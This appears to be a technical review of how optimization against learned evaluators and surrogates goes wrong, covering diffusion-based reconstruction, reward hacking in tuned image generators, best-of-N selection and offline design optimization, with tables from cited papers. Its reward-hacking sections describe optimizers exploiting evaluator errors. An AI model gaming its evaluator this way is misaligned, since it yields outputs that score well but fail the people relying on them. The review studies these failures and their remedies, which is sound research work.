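Scientists can sometimes say how their prior is likely to be wrong. Wang and Bouman's method, PIVOT, tests such a suspicion. They alter the training images at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 and train one diffusion model on all strengths. For a new observation, they draw reconstructions from the mixture of all these priors and calculate which strengths could have produced each one. Averaging the results gives the probability of each strength given the data. They then repeat the procedure on simulated observations with and without the suspected feature to learn what the instrument can detect.

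The seismic test used earthquake travel times to infer wave speeds in different parts of the ground. The original prior contained only flat layers, and the suspected omission was an elliptical body such as a magma chamber. PIVOT found the simulated chambers and their approximate strength, and reported little discrepancy where there were no chambers. But it also added ellipses to some ground with curved faults, which had no chambers but had features of a similar shape. A high strength therefore shows that the proposed change improves the fit, but the change may still be the wrong explanation.

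Wang and Bouman also applied the test to observations of the black hole M87* from four days in April 2017. When they tested for an extra bright spot, only 2, 2, 3 and 7 of 64 simulated observations without one had a higher average strength than the real data on the respective days. The spot always appeared southwest of the ring, where a jet might be. When they tested for a stretched ring, the average strength in the real data fell between the 50th and 87.5th percentiles of the simulations, and even simulated round rings often gave high or uncertain strengths. Wang and Bouman call this result inconclusive because the telescopes can barely detect such stretching.

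The device that measures only the sum of two pixels shows a limit of any such test. Suppose the prior is centered at (5, 5) with equal spread in both pixels, and the device gives an exact reading of 14. The reconstruction is (7, 7). If a scientist suspects that one pixel is brighter than the other but that their sum is unchanged, every strength of that suspicion explains the reading equally well, so the test can't choose among them. If the scientist instead suspects that only the first pixel is brighter than the prior assumes, the data support moving the prior to (9, 5), which fits the reading perfectly. But the reading shows only that the prior's sum was wrong, and the scientist chose which pixel to brighten. If the truth is (5, 9), the move doubles the reconstruction's error, from 2.8 to 5.7.

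### Measuring hallucination

The usual scores don't distinguish invented details from other errors. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as apparently meaningful content that the reconstruction method introduces or amplifies and that is unfaithful to the true image. The definition includes visible artifacts and plausible details that can be recognized as false only by comparison with the true image, but excludes blur and missing texture.

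Jin and colleagues trace these details to the step in which the diffusion model proposes a change, before the solver corrects it with the data. They modify DPS to calculate the proposed change at a slightly displaced image and then apply it to the current one. People compared the two methods' results for faces with a large square missing. In the comparisons where judges could see the true image and a majority preferred one result, the majority chose the new method 91.1% of the time. For deblurring more varied photographs, most comparisons were ties. These figures measure which method people found more faithful, so they don't establish how often either one hallucinates.

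The way researchers report results can also hide hallucinations. *Beyond Best-of-k* (Kocabas, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies phase retrieval, where the instrument records the strengths of an image's component waves but not their positions. Upside-down and color-inverted versions of a face give the same readings as the original, and existing solvers sometimes return them even though the prior contains only normal upright faces. A solver may settle early on a plausible face that doesn't fit the data, then improve the fit by moving to a nearby image that is no longer plausible.

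Many papers run such a solver k times and report the result closest to the true image. If each run has an independent 30% chance of failing, four runs all fail only 0.8% of the time, so the reported results look nearly perfect. Real users can't select a result this way because they don't have the true image. Kocabas and colleagues instead keep several candidates during a single run and replace those that are implausible under the prior, which reduced these failures.

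### Accidental errors and deliberate search

An evaluator corresponds to the likelihood, not the prior, so the tests with wrong angles are closer to evaluator error than the tests with wrong training images. Most methods lost only 1 to 3 dB in the wrong-angle tests. This is weak evidence that evaluator errors do little harm, because the angle errors were random and the solver's objective did not reward images on which they mattered most.

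Testing an evaluator with random changes can greatly understate the error that optimizing against it would produce. Suppose an evaluator of 256 × 256 grayscale images has an error that grows by 1 per unit of distance in one direction and doesn't change in any perpendicular direction. The image has 65,536 pixels, so a random step of length 1 typically changes the error by 1/√65,536, or 1/256. A search that follows the evaluator's gradient can take the whole step in the bad direction, raising the error by 1, if the true score is nearly flat there. The random test would understate that increase by a factor of 256. An evaluator that fails such a test is probably unsafe to optimize against, but one that passes may still be unsafe.

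Wang and Bouman's calibration applies more directly to learned evaluators. A developer who suspects that a reward model overrates long answers could train another on preferences with a known bias toward length, and check whether the available trusted labels are enough to detect it. If they aren't, finding no such bias in the original model is weak evidence that it is absent, as with the telescopes' result on ellipticity.

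## Experiments that optimize images against a network's score

The solvers in the previous benchmarks searched for images that matched measured data. If a network's score replaces the data, the same kind of search produces an image that scores well, whatever it looks like to a person. Researchers first did this to learn what image classifiers respond to, and later to make image generators produce pictures that people prefer. They tried norm penalties, total variation and learned priors on much the same task, so we can compare what each one prevents.

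### Searching over pixels

A classifier turns pixels into class scores through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's output Φ₀ for a photograph. Starting from random noise, they then searched for an image x with the same output. This is an inverse problem with a nonlinear forward operator Φ and no measurement noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, added activation maximization, the search for an image that makes one chosen unit of the network respond as strongly as possible. The unit then plays the part of a learned evaluator. Both searches minimize

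C·ℓ(x) + N(x) + V(x)

For inversion, ℓ is the relative squared misfit ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²/‖Φ₀‖², and for activation maximization it is the negative of the unit's scaled response. N penalizes the image's norm, and V penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Since C multiplies the data term, the penalty strength is effectively 1/C.

With a very weak penalty, the search still matched the deepest layers accurately, but fine-grained noise dominated the images, which Mahendran and Vedaldi said had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". The problem again didn't show up in the misfit, partly because of the layers' sizes. The last layer outputs 1,000 numbers, while the image has about 155,000 pixel values, so many images fit, and a penalty can choose among them without making the fit much worse. Making V a hundred times stronger raised the error from 5.3% to 8.5% at the last layer, but from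 10% to 41% at the first, which retains much more of the image.

The norm penalty adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values. Without some restriction, the search would never finish, because in a network without internal normalization, multiplying an image's contrast also multiplies the response. A hard limit on brightness isn't enough, since many pixels then end up at the limit. But the norm penalty can't remove the fine-grained noise, because shuffling a photograph's pixels into noise leaves the penalty unchanged.

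Total variation does depend on how pixels are arranged, and penalizing it produced cleaner images with one new fault, isolated bright or dark spikes. Many networks process only some positions in detail, and a spike at such a position can change the response while adding little total variation. Suppose one pixel must be 1 unit above a flat background to produce the desired response. It differs by 1 from each of its four neighbors, so the total variation is 4. Raising those neighbors by 0.25 would make a smoother bump but increase the total variation to 6. If the differences are squared, the same change lowers the penalty from 4 to 3. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore used squared differences in most experiments, which removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Their earlier paper called this penalty total variation, and a footnote in the later one corrects the name.

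They also shifted the image by a few random pixels before each evaluation, called jitter, which gave larger and crisper structures. Images recovered from the deepest layers still often contained several copies of an animal, or its parts in the wrong places. These images are smooth and have plausible local patterns, so a penalty on neighboring pixels does not rule them out. Yet with suitable penalties, the classifier assigned the recovered image to the same class as the original photograph more than 80% of the time in most cases.

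In a small study, 13 people compared images recovered with no penalty, a weak penalty and a strong one, and chose whichever was easier to understand. Some penalty was always better than none, and for very deep layers the strong one was best. The study tested inversion, not activation maximization, and it measured how understandable the images were, which a penalty can improve by supplying what the network ignores.

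### Searching a generator's inputs

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced the handwritten penalties with a learned prior. They trained a generator G to turn a vector z of 4,096 numbers back into a photograph, then kept G fixed. To visualize a unit, they adjusted z to increase the unit's response to G(z), with a penalty on the size of z. The resulting images were far more realistic than earlier ones, with recognizable objects, natural colors and backgrounds.

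When a search is restricted to a generator's inputs, only the classifier's errors on images the generator can produce matter, and those images contain little of the noise that an unrestricted search finds. The generator's learned prior also makes the result harder to interpret. If the image for a "candle" unit shows a table under the candle, the classifier may respond to tables, or the generator may have learned to put tables under candles. Invented details in medical scans create the same ambiguity.

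### Why tuned image generators collapse

More recent work tunes the generator itself, usually a diffusion model that turns a written prompt into an image. The evaluators are networks trained on people's choices between images, such as PickScore and HPSv2. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most such evaluators agree with held-out human choices at most 65–70% of the time.

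Jena and colleagues prove that maximizing the average score without restriction makes the generator produce only the top-scoring image for each prompt. If the generator gave any probability to a lower-scoring image, moving that probability to the best one would raise the average. They also explain why an earlier remedy, randomly switching off most of the evaluator's connections during training, had not helped. Averaging over the random choices gives a new score, which has its own best image.

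They call this reward hacking and conclude that it doesn't come from deficiencies in the evaluator. That is true of the loss of variety, which optimizing even a perfect score would cause, as Korbak and colleagues had noted. But the proof doesn't cover exploitation, for which there is separate evidence. The tuned models in these experiments consistently had lower CLIP scores than the original models, so by another network's measure their images matched the prompts less well.

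Jena and colleagues then compared ways of keeping the tuned model near the original, using the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger XL. XL produced its best images with a KL penalty of strength 10, but version 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. A penalty strength that works for one generator can therefore be a hundred times too large for another. Testing each value took 32 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

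A cheaper method shrinks the change in the network's weights after training. If tuning moved the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, the developer uses

θ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀)/(1 + α)

Jena and colleagues show that this is the exact solution of a regularized problem if the training objective is approximately quadratic near θ₁. They describe the penalty as Tikhonov regularization, but it scales with the objective's curvature in each direction of weight space. A plain squared penalty would multiply the change in a direction with curvature h by h/(h + α). With α = 1, it would halve a change in a direction of curvature 1 and almost cancel one in a direction of curvature 0.01. The curvature-scaled penalty halves both, so it lacks the main benefit of Tikhonov regularization in reconstruction, which is filtering out poorly determined directions.

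In a diffusion model, the early sampling steps settle the overall composition and the later ones add detail. Jena and colleagues' own method therefore starts with the original model and gradually switches to the tuned one. In a study with 36 participants, this mixture received 77% to 87% of the votes for variety against the tuned model alone, depending on the generator and the evaluator. The method assumes that a high-scoring image lies close to each composition the original model produces. Jena and colleagues note that this is usually true for changes of style, but may fail if the prompt requires a different number or arrangement of objects.

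### Limits on noise and limits on images

A developer can also keep the generator's weights fixed and adjust the random noise from which it makes an image. Direct noise optimization (DNO) does this by following the evaluator's gradient back to the noise, and it penalizes noise that would be improbable under the usual Gaussian distribution. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that such a penalty can't prevent exploitation, because two nearly identical noise inputs may produce very different images.

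Their proof uses a simple process that multiplies a number by θ and adds fresh noise of variance σ² at each step. Starting from z₁ or z₂, it gives two distributions of outcomes, and if θ is above 1, their KL divergence after many steps is about

(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

For σ = 1 and starting points 0.1 apart, this is 0.001 if θ is 1.1, but 50 if θ is 100. The divergence still goes to zero as the starting points approach each other, so the result doesn't show that a noise limit is useless for a particular generator. It does show that the limit would have to be much tighter for some generators than for others, and a developer usually doesn't know how tight.

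In high dimensions, checking the length of the starting noise also may not reveal that a search has exploited the evaluator's errors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random values, whose squared length averages 16,384 and typically varies by about 181. Moving the noise by 5 in a direction that mixes all the values changes each one by about 0.04 and the squared length by about 25, which is well within the normal variation. Yet random sampling would go that far in that particular direction only once in 3.5 million draws. If the direction makes an image more saturated and the evaluator overrates saturation, a gradient search can reach an image that random sampling would almost never produce.

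Zhai and colleagues instead penalize an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. They compare the sizes of the diffusion model's corrections when it starts from the original noise and from the adjusted noise. This is a rough substitute for the KL divergence, because two different images can have corrections of equal total size, and the estimate can be negative, which a KL divergence never is.

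They tested it on 45 animals with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The evaluator was Aesthetic Score, a network that rates how attractive an image is. A language model, GPT-4o, then chose between each result and an image from the original generator, so a 50% win rate would mean no preference.

| Method | Average Aesthetic Score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.37 | – |
| Best of 30 samples | 6.04 | 51% |
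| Best of 40 samples | 6.08 | 56% |
| Best of 50 samples | 6.11 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% |

DNO had by far the highest proxy score and the only result below 50%. Its images were also much further from the original generator's than MIRA's were (0.281 against 0.063 on a standard distance measure). In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons. That figure was only 56% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL with HPSv2 as the evaluator.

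The table alone doesn't prove that limiting changes to the image works better than limiting changes to the noise, because MIRA barely raised the score. DNO might have done as well if it had stopped early at 5.65. The tests with darkness as the target are more informative. In those tests, MIRA achieved 84% of DNO's gain in the score, and GPT-4o chose its images over the originals 89% of the time, compared with 67% for DNO. DNO tended to produce almost completely black pictures, leaving out the white cat in the prompt. MIRA's pictures were nearly as dark on average, so weaker optimization can't easily explain the difference. However, GPT-4o was told to favor natural lighting and avoid completely black images, so its judging criteria matched MIRA's aims.

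These results fit a simple inequality. Suppose the generator moves an image by at most L for each unit of change in the noise, and the evaluator's error changes by at most h for each unit of change in the image. A change of size d in the noise can then alter the error by as much as

h·L·d

Limiting the noise controls only d. Limiting the network's weights also controls only d, with L now measuring how strongly the weights affect the images. Limiting changes to the images removes L but not h, which can be very large if it refers to differences between pixels. Other researchers had shown that changes too small to see can make a classifier assign an image to any class they choose. The penalty has to use a distance over which the evaluator's error grows slowly, and neither the size of the noise nor the size of the pixel changes reliably meets that condition.

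### Errors that every evaluator shares

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro against several evaluators. HPS rates images by predicted human preference. GDino uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present. ORM is a multimodal language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. Training against each evaluator mainly improved the scores related to it. HPS rewarded vivid, oversaturated colors, while GDino and ORM rewarded plain scenes with a central object.

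All of them left structural faults, such as extra limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with such a fault and one without, and checked which image each evaluator scored higher, counting ties as half.

| Evaluator | Prefers the sound image | Ties | Prefers the faulty image | Accuracy |
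|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

GDino and ORM produce many ties, in which both images contain the requested objects. These ties are the evaluator's counterpart to a null space. Aesthetic Score scores the faulty image higher more often than not, so optimizing against it would tend to make faults more common.

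Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They asked a general vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and used about 200 labeled images to improve the wording of the question automatically. The score is the probability that the model answers no. This amounts to measuring a direction that the other evaluators do not measure.

GPT-4o rated the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. The overall rating weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and attractiveness at 10%.

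| Training score | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 7B model | Realism, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.661 |

Training on HPS lowered the larger model's overall rating but raised the smaller model's by almost 30%. The smaller model was probably so weak at first that even a crude preference for attractive pictures distinguished its better images from its worse ones. The larger model had already made most of those improvements, so more of its remaining gain in score came from saturation. Whether an evaluator is good enough therefore also depends on the generator. Combining HPS with GDino clearly improved on the untrained 7B model, although Hong and colleagues found that the images were still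 oversaturated.

### Penalizing only the doubtful images

A KL penalty on every image also discourages real improvements. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) therefore applies it only to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy. It compares how an image ranks under the optimized score with how it ranks under two other evaluators, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the others on the first but only 20% and 30% on the other two, an average of 25%, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 and receives the penalty. The method also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

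The main tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, which generates several images for each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. The score being optimized was GenEval, which checks the number, color and position of objects. After 2,000 steps, the results were:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
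| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalized training, with much smaller losses on other quality measures. HPSv3 and PickScore, two preference scores not used in training, still ended slightly below their starting values. Training with the ordinary penalty raised both but reached a lower GenEval score. He and colleagues also report Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalize. All the quality measures are learned evaluators, so they could share an error.

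The method for finding doubtful images has the same weakness. In the test by Hong and colleagues, Aesthetic Score gave the faulty image the higher score in most pairs, and ImageReward did so in almost a third. A picture with an extra arm can rank highly on all the scores, in which case the method doesn't penalize it.

Replacing the reference model weakens the guarantee in another way, because the theorems on penalized optimization use the distance from a fixed reference policy. If each stage moves a Gaussian distribution by the same small amount in the same direction, 20 stages move it 20 times as far, and its KL divergence from the starting point is 400 times that of a single stage. A limit on each stage bounds the total only if the number of stages is also limited.

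However, a penalty strong enough to be safe can also limit how much the model improves. He et al. trained a model on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with an ordinary KL penalty of 0.04, 28% with no penalty, and 38% with GARDO.

He and colleagues found another source of error in GRPO itself. The method normally divides each image's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the images score almost the same, this division turns tiny and probably meaningless differences into large ones, much like dividing by a small singular value in an inverse problem. Removing the division slightly raised HPSv3, from 6.73 to 6.91, in the unpenalized GenEval run.

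### Does choosing among samples find the errors?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 against building agents that search for the plans an evaluator rates most highly. Any realistic evaluator will overrate some plans, and among a vast number of possible plans, the highest scores are likely to belong to those it overrates the most. The search therefore selects for adversarial inputs, which exploit the evaluator's errors, and a more powerful search finds worse ones. A common reply is that instead of searching all possible plans, an agent can draw some from a good generative model and choose the best, because adversarial inputs will hardly ever appear among such samples.

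The pixel searches support Turner's argument when the search is unrestricted. They used the network's gradient, which an agent judging plans may not have, but the gradient isn't essential. In an experiment that Mahendran and Vedaldi describe, Nguyen and colleagues altered images by trial and error with a genetic algorithm, and they also obtained pictures that a classifier confidently assigned to a class they didn't resemble.

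DNO shows that a good generative model isn't enough if the search can steer it. Its images came from the same generator as the best-of-N samples but scored far higher. The best-of-N scores in the table rise almost exactly as they would if each animal's scores followed a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.33. By that measure, DNO's average gain is about 11 standard deviations. If the Gaussian shape continued that far, matching DNO's gain by sampling would take around 10²⁸ images per prompt, and a million would reach a score of only about 7.0.

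The results fit the reply for up to 50 samples. The preference for best-of-N images over the originals never fell below 50%, and Zhai and colleagues found no clear decline as N grew. With brightness as the target, the rate fell from 80% to 76% between 30 and 50 samples, a difference of about two animals out of 45. When they gave MIRA and best-of-50 the same computing time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images for attractiveness only 53% of the time.

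These values of N are too close together to show what happens with many more samples. The answer depends on how often the generator produces an overrated image. If such an image outscores everything else, best-of-N selects one whenever the N samples include it:

| Frequency of overrated images | N = 50 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | almost 100% |
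| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 10% |

The reply therefore holds only up to a certain number of samples, and that number is lower with a poorer generator or evaluator. In Huang and colleagues' language-model tests, using the weakest evaluator to pick the best of 8,192 samples gave worse answers than taking a single sample. The reply also depends on overrated outputs being rare, but the structural faults that Hong and colleagues studied are not rare. Even with only two images, one sound and one faulty, choosing by Aesthetic Score would select the faulty one 58% of the time.

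Reinforcement learning complicates the reply further, because it too only selects among samples. GRPO compares a few dozen images at a time, all from the current model, and none of them needs to be unusual. But each selection changes the model that generates the next samples. If every round makes the average image more saturated by a tenth of the original standard deviation, 100 rounds raise the average saturation by 10 standard deviations. A single round of best-of-N would need about 10²³ samples to find an image that saturated.

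## Experiments that optimize designs against a surrogate

The image experiments had no definitive score, so researchers judged the results by people's preferences or by other networks. For materials, molecules and robots, a simulator or laboratory can often provide one by measuring how well a design works. Each measurement may be slow or expensive, so engineers fit a surrogate, a network that predicts the measurement, and search for the design with the best prediction. In offline model-based optimization, they train the surrogate on a fixed set of past measurements and take no new ones until the search is over. The final test shows how much of the predicted improvement was real.

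Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review this field in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They use the term "objective hacking" for reward hacking in this setting, where the optimizer exploits the surrogate. In their Bayesian formulation, the surrogate supplies the likelihood and a generative model of plausible designs can supply the prior, although many methods leave out the prior.

### A learned forward operator

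Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, study an inverse problem in which the forward operator is itself a surrogate. The unknown x is the permeability of a porous material at each point, and y is the desired fluid pressure. A differential equation gives the true operator F. A network F̂ approximates it after training on 6,000 examples, and a search can follow its gradient. If Δ(x) = F(x) − F̂(x) is the surrogate's error, the true misfit splits into

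‖F(x) − y‖² = ‖F̂(x) − y‖² + 2⟨F̂(x) − y, Δ(x)⟩ + ‖Δ(x)‖²

The first term on the right is the surrogate misfit, and Yang and colleagues call the other two the residual. The search lowers only the surrogate misfit. When that reaches zero, the true misfit equals the surrogate's squared error, ‖Δ(x)‖². For instance, if the target is 10 and the surrogate predicts 10 for a design whose true response is 4, the search stops at a true misfit of 36. The classical operator-error bounds assume a known limit on Δ, but a network has no such limit far from its training data.

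Their remedy resembles that of Bora and colleagues. They train a generator on permeability maps and adjust its input instead of adjusting the map directly. The table shows how closely the pressure from each result matches the target. Permeability can take any positive value in the continuous version of the task, but only 4 or 12 in the clipped version.

| Method | Relative error, continuous | Maximum error, continuous | Relative error, clipped | Seconds |
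|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's direct answer, no search | 0.037 | 0.507 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Random sampling with the surrogate | 0.038 | 0.477 | 0.011 | 179 |
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 757 | 0.052 | 22.7 |
| Gradient search from a generator's answer | 0.134 | 9.416 | 0.013 | 22.7 |
| Gradient search over the generator's inputs | 0.023 | 0.236 | 0.011 | 9.16 |

In the continuous task, searching freely from a generator's answer gave an error more than three times that of the direct answer. A good starting point is therefore not enough if the search can leave the region where the surrogate is accurate. The same search helped in the clipped task, where even a random start did little damage. Permeability has no upper limit in the continuous task, which may have given the search more room to find the surrogate's errors. All these results measure error in the pressure,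 so they don't show whether the recovered permeability is correct where the pressure barely depends on it.

Yang and colleagues also give an error bound. Suppose that the surrogate's error is at most ε on everything the generator can produce, that the generator can come within a distance g of the ideal design, and that the response changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

true misfit ≤ best possible misfit + L·g + 2ε

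With L = 2, g = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra misfit of 0.12, of which 0.10 comes from the generator's limited range, so a better surrogate would hardly help. Yang and colleagues apply the limit L to the surrogate, but the bound then also requires the surrogate to be accurate at the ideal design, which may lie outside the generator's range. Applying L to the true operator avoids this requirement.

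As in plug-and-play reconstruction, accurate predictions are not enough for a gradient search. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a guide to the type of network used here, treats reliable gradients as a separate requirement for successful design.

### Lowering the surrogate's scores

Instead of restricting the search, developers can correct the surrogate where the search is likely to exploit it. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, introduced an early and influential method of this kind, known as COMs. During training, the algorithm repeatedly takes designs from the data and moves each one 50 steps up the surrogate's gradient. It then adjusts the surrogate to minimize

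½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (average score at the endpoints − average score on the data)

This lowers the scores of designs that the search would find and raises the scores of known designs. The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays within the region that training has corrected.

A simple case shows how large the correction is. If the surrogate could set each design's score separately, setting the derivative of this expression to zero would give

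r̂(x) = r(x) − α(w(x) − 1)

where w is the frequency of a design among the endpoints divided by its frequency in the data. With α = 0.05, a design that makes up 1% of the data and 20% of the endpoints loses 0.95 points. One that makes up 50% of the data and 30% of the endpoints gains 0.02. The average deduction over the endpoints is α times the chi-squared divergence between endpoints and data, so in this case COMs build the chi-squared penalty into the evaluator.

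The surrogate can thus still overrate some designs. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the network, that for a large enough α the average score at the endpoints is no higher than the true average. An endpoint that never appears in the data has an infinite w, and only the network's smoothness and a limit on the correction keep its score from falling indefinitely. The algorithm sets α automatically to keep the average score at the endpoints no more than a chosen margin above the average on the data. Trabucco and colleagues warn that too large an α would prevent the search from leaving the data at all.

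Conservative objective models (COMs) were tested on seven tasks from Design-Bench, which includes robot bodies, DNA sequences and superconducting materials. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged by the best true score among them. COMs had a normalized average score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates.

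### Smoothing the surrogate

Later that year, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) proposed RoMA, a method meant to remove the narrow false peaks that gradient searches find. It first trains the surrogate on randomly displaced designs while perturbing the network's weights in the most harmful direction within a small range. Then, before each step of the search, it adjusts the weights slightly to flatten the surrogate around the current design while keeping that design's predicted score nearly the same.

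Training on displaced designs makes the surrogate approximate a local average of the measurements. With dense data on a single variable, a bell-shaped peak one-tenth as wide as the displacements would lose about 90% of its height. This helps if the peak is an error, but a real peak would shrink just as much, and a broad overestimate would remain. Real peaks can be narrow, since changing one amino acid may abruptly alter a protein's properties. Trabucco and colleagues had already cautioned that smoothing may fail when the true score isn't smooth.

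On six Design-Bench tasks, RoMA's best designs averaged 1.705 on a scale where 1 is the best design in the data. COMs averaged 1.589 and plain ascent 1.237. The median of RoMA's 128 proposals averaged 1.103, against 0.862 for plain ascent, so the improvement wasn't limited to a few lucky designs. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" scores came from simulators or from networks trained on large data sets, not from physical experiments.

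### A critic that keeps designs near the data

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, leave the surrogate unchanged and restrict the search. They train a critic c to give higher values to known designs than to newly proposed ones, much like the adversarial regularizer for image reconstruction. A proposed design must score at least as high with the critic as the average known design. The search therefore maximizes

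r̂(x) + λ[c(x) − average of c over the data]

and the algorithm updates λ as it proceeds. For each of up to 200 penalty strengths, it samples random designs and finds the one where the combined gradient is closest to zero. It then chooses the strength whose design gives the tightest estimate of the constrained optimum. Training resumes on the critic after every few rounds of proposals, which helps it respond to new kinds of unrealistic design.

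The constraint is strict enough to exclude about half of the known designs, possibly including the best one, if the critic's values for them are spread evenly around their average. Like the image critic, this critic may also wrongly pass designs unlike any in its training data.

Yao and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks, allowing each method either one or 128 true tests. They combined their critic with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose new candidates. One task was to maximize penalized LogP, a formula that gives higher scores to oily molecules with few rings. The best molecule in the data scored 11.3.

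| Method | Mean rank, 1 test | Mean rank, 128 tests | LogP, 1 test | LogP, 128 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 9.0 | 11.0 | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization | 8.8 | 6.6 | −52.5 | 135.3 |
| With critic | 3.8 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 122.1 |
| COMs | 5.5 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| RoMA | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 10.8 |

Yao and colleagues traced a poor result from plain Bayesian optimization on LogP to a molecule with two rings. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data had two or more rings. The surrogate's root-mean-square error was 25.5 on these molecules and 4.6 overall, so they accounted for about 83% of the total squared error. The overall error was therefore a poor guide to the surrogate's reliability on the kind of molecule the search selected.

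With a fixed penalty, performance depended strongly on λ. Among six versions of the method, each tested once per task, the mean rank was 4.5 without a penalty, 2.4 with λ fixed at 4, 4.8 when following the critic alone, and 1.9 with the automatic rule. No fixed λ was best on every task. The automatic rule uses no true scores, so these results don't guarantee that it will choose well on a new problem.

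### A later comparison

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The designs are robot bodies in the Ant and D'Kitty tasks, and DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to a protein in the TF-Bind tasks. Each method again proposed 128 designs. A score of 1 matches the best design in the full data set, but the optimizers saw only the worse designs in that set.

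| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 1.712 | 0.725 | 0.463 | 0.944 | 0.641 | 12.2 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| RoMA | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 20.1 |
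| Bayesian optimization with critic | 0.038 | 0.719 | 0.374 | 0.926 | 0.619 | 21.1 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

COMs rank only slightly above plain ascent, but ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. When plain ascent wins, the margin is small, but on Ant it scores well below the best known design. It averages 0.65 over the five tasks, compared with 0.78 for COMs and 0.82 for UGTL, the method that Qian and colleagues propose.

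RoMA and the critic method each came first in their own papers, but here they rank below plain ascent. The choice of tasks explains part of this. The critic method scores almost the same on D'Kitty as it did in the tests by Yao and colleagues, but it fails on Ant, which those tests didn't include. RoMA's original tests included a robot controller and a molecule task that are missing here. These reversals suggest that neither method reliably prevents exploitation on a new problem, and that a method's high average on one set of tasks is weak evidence that it will prevent exploitation on others.

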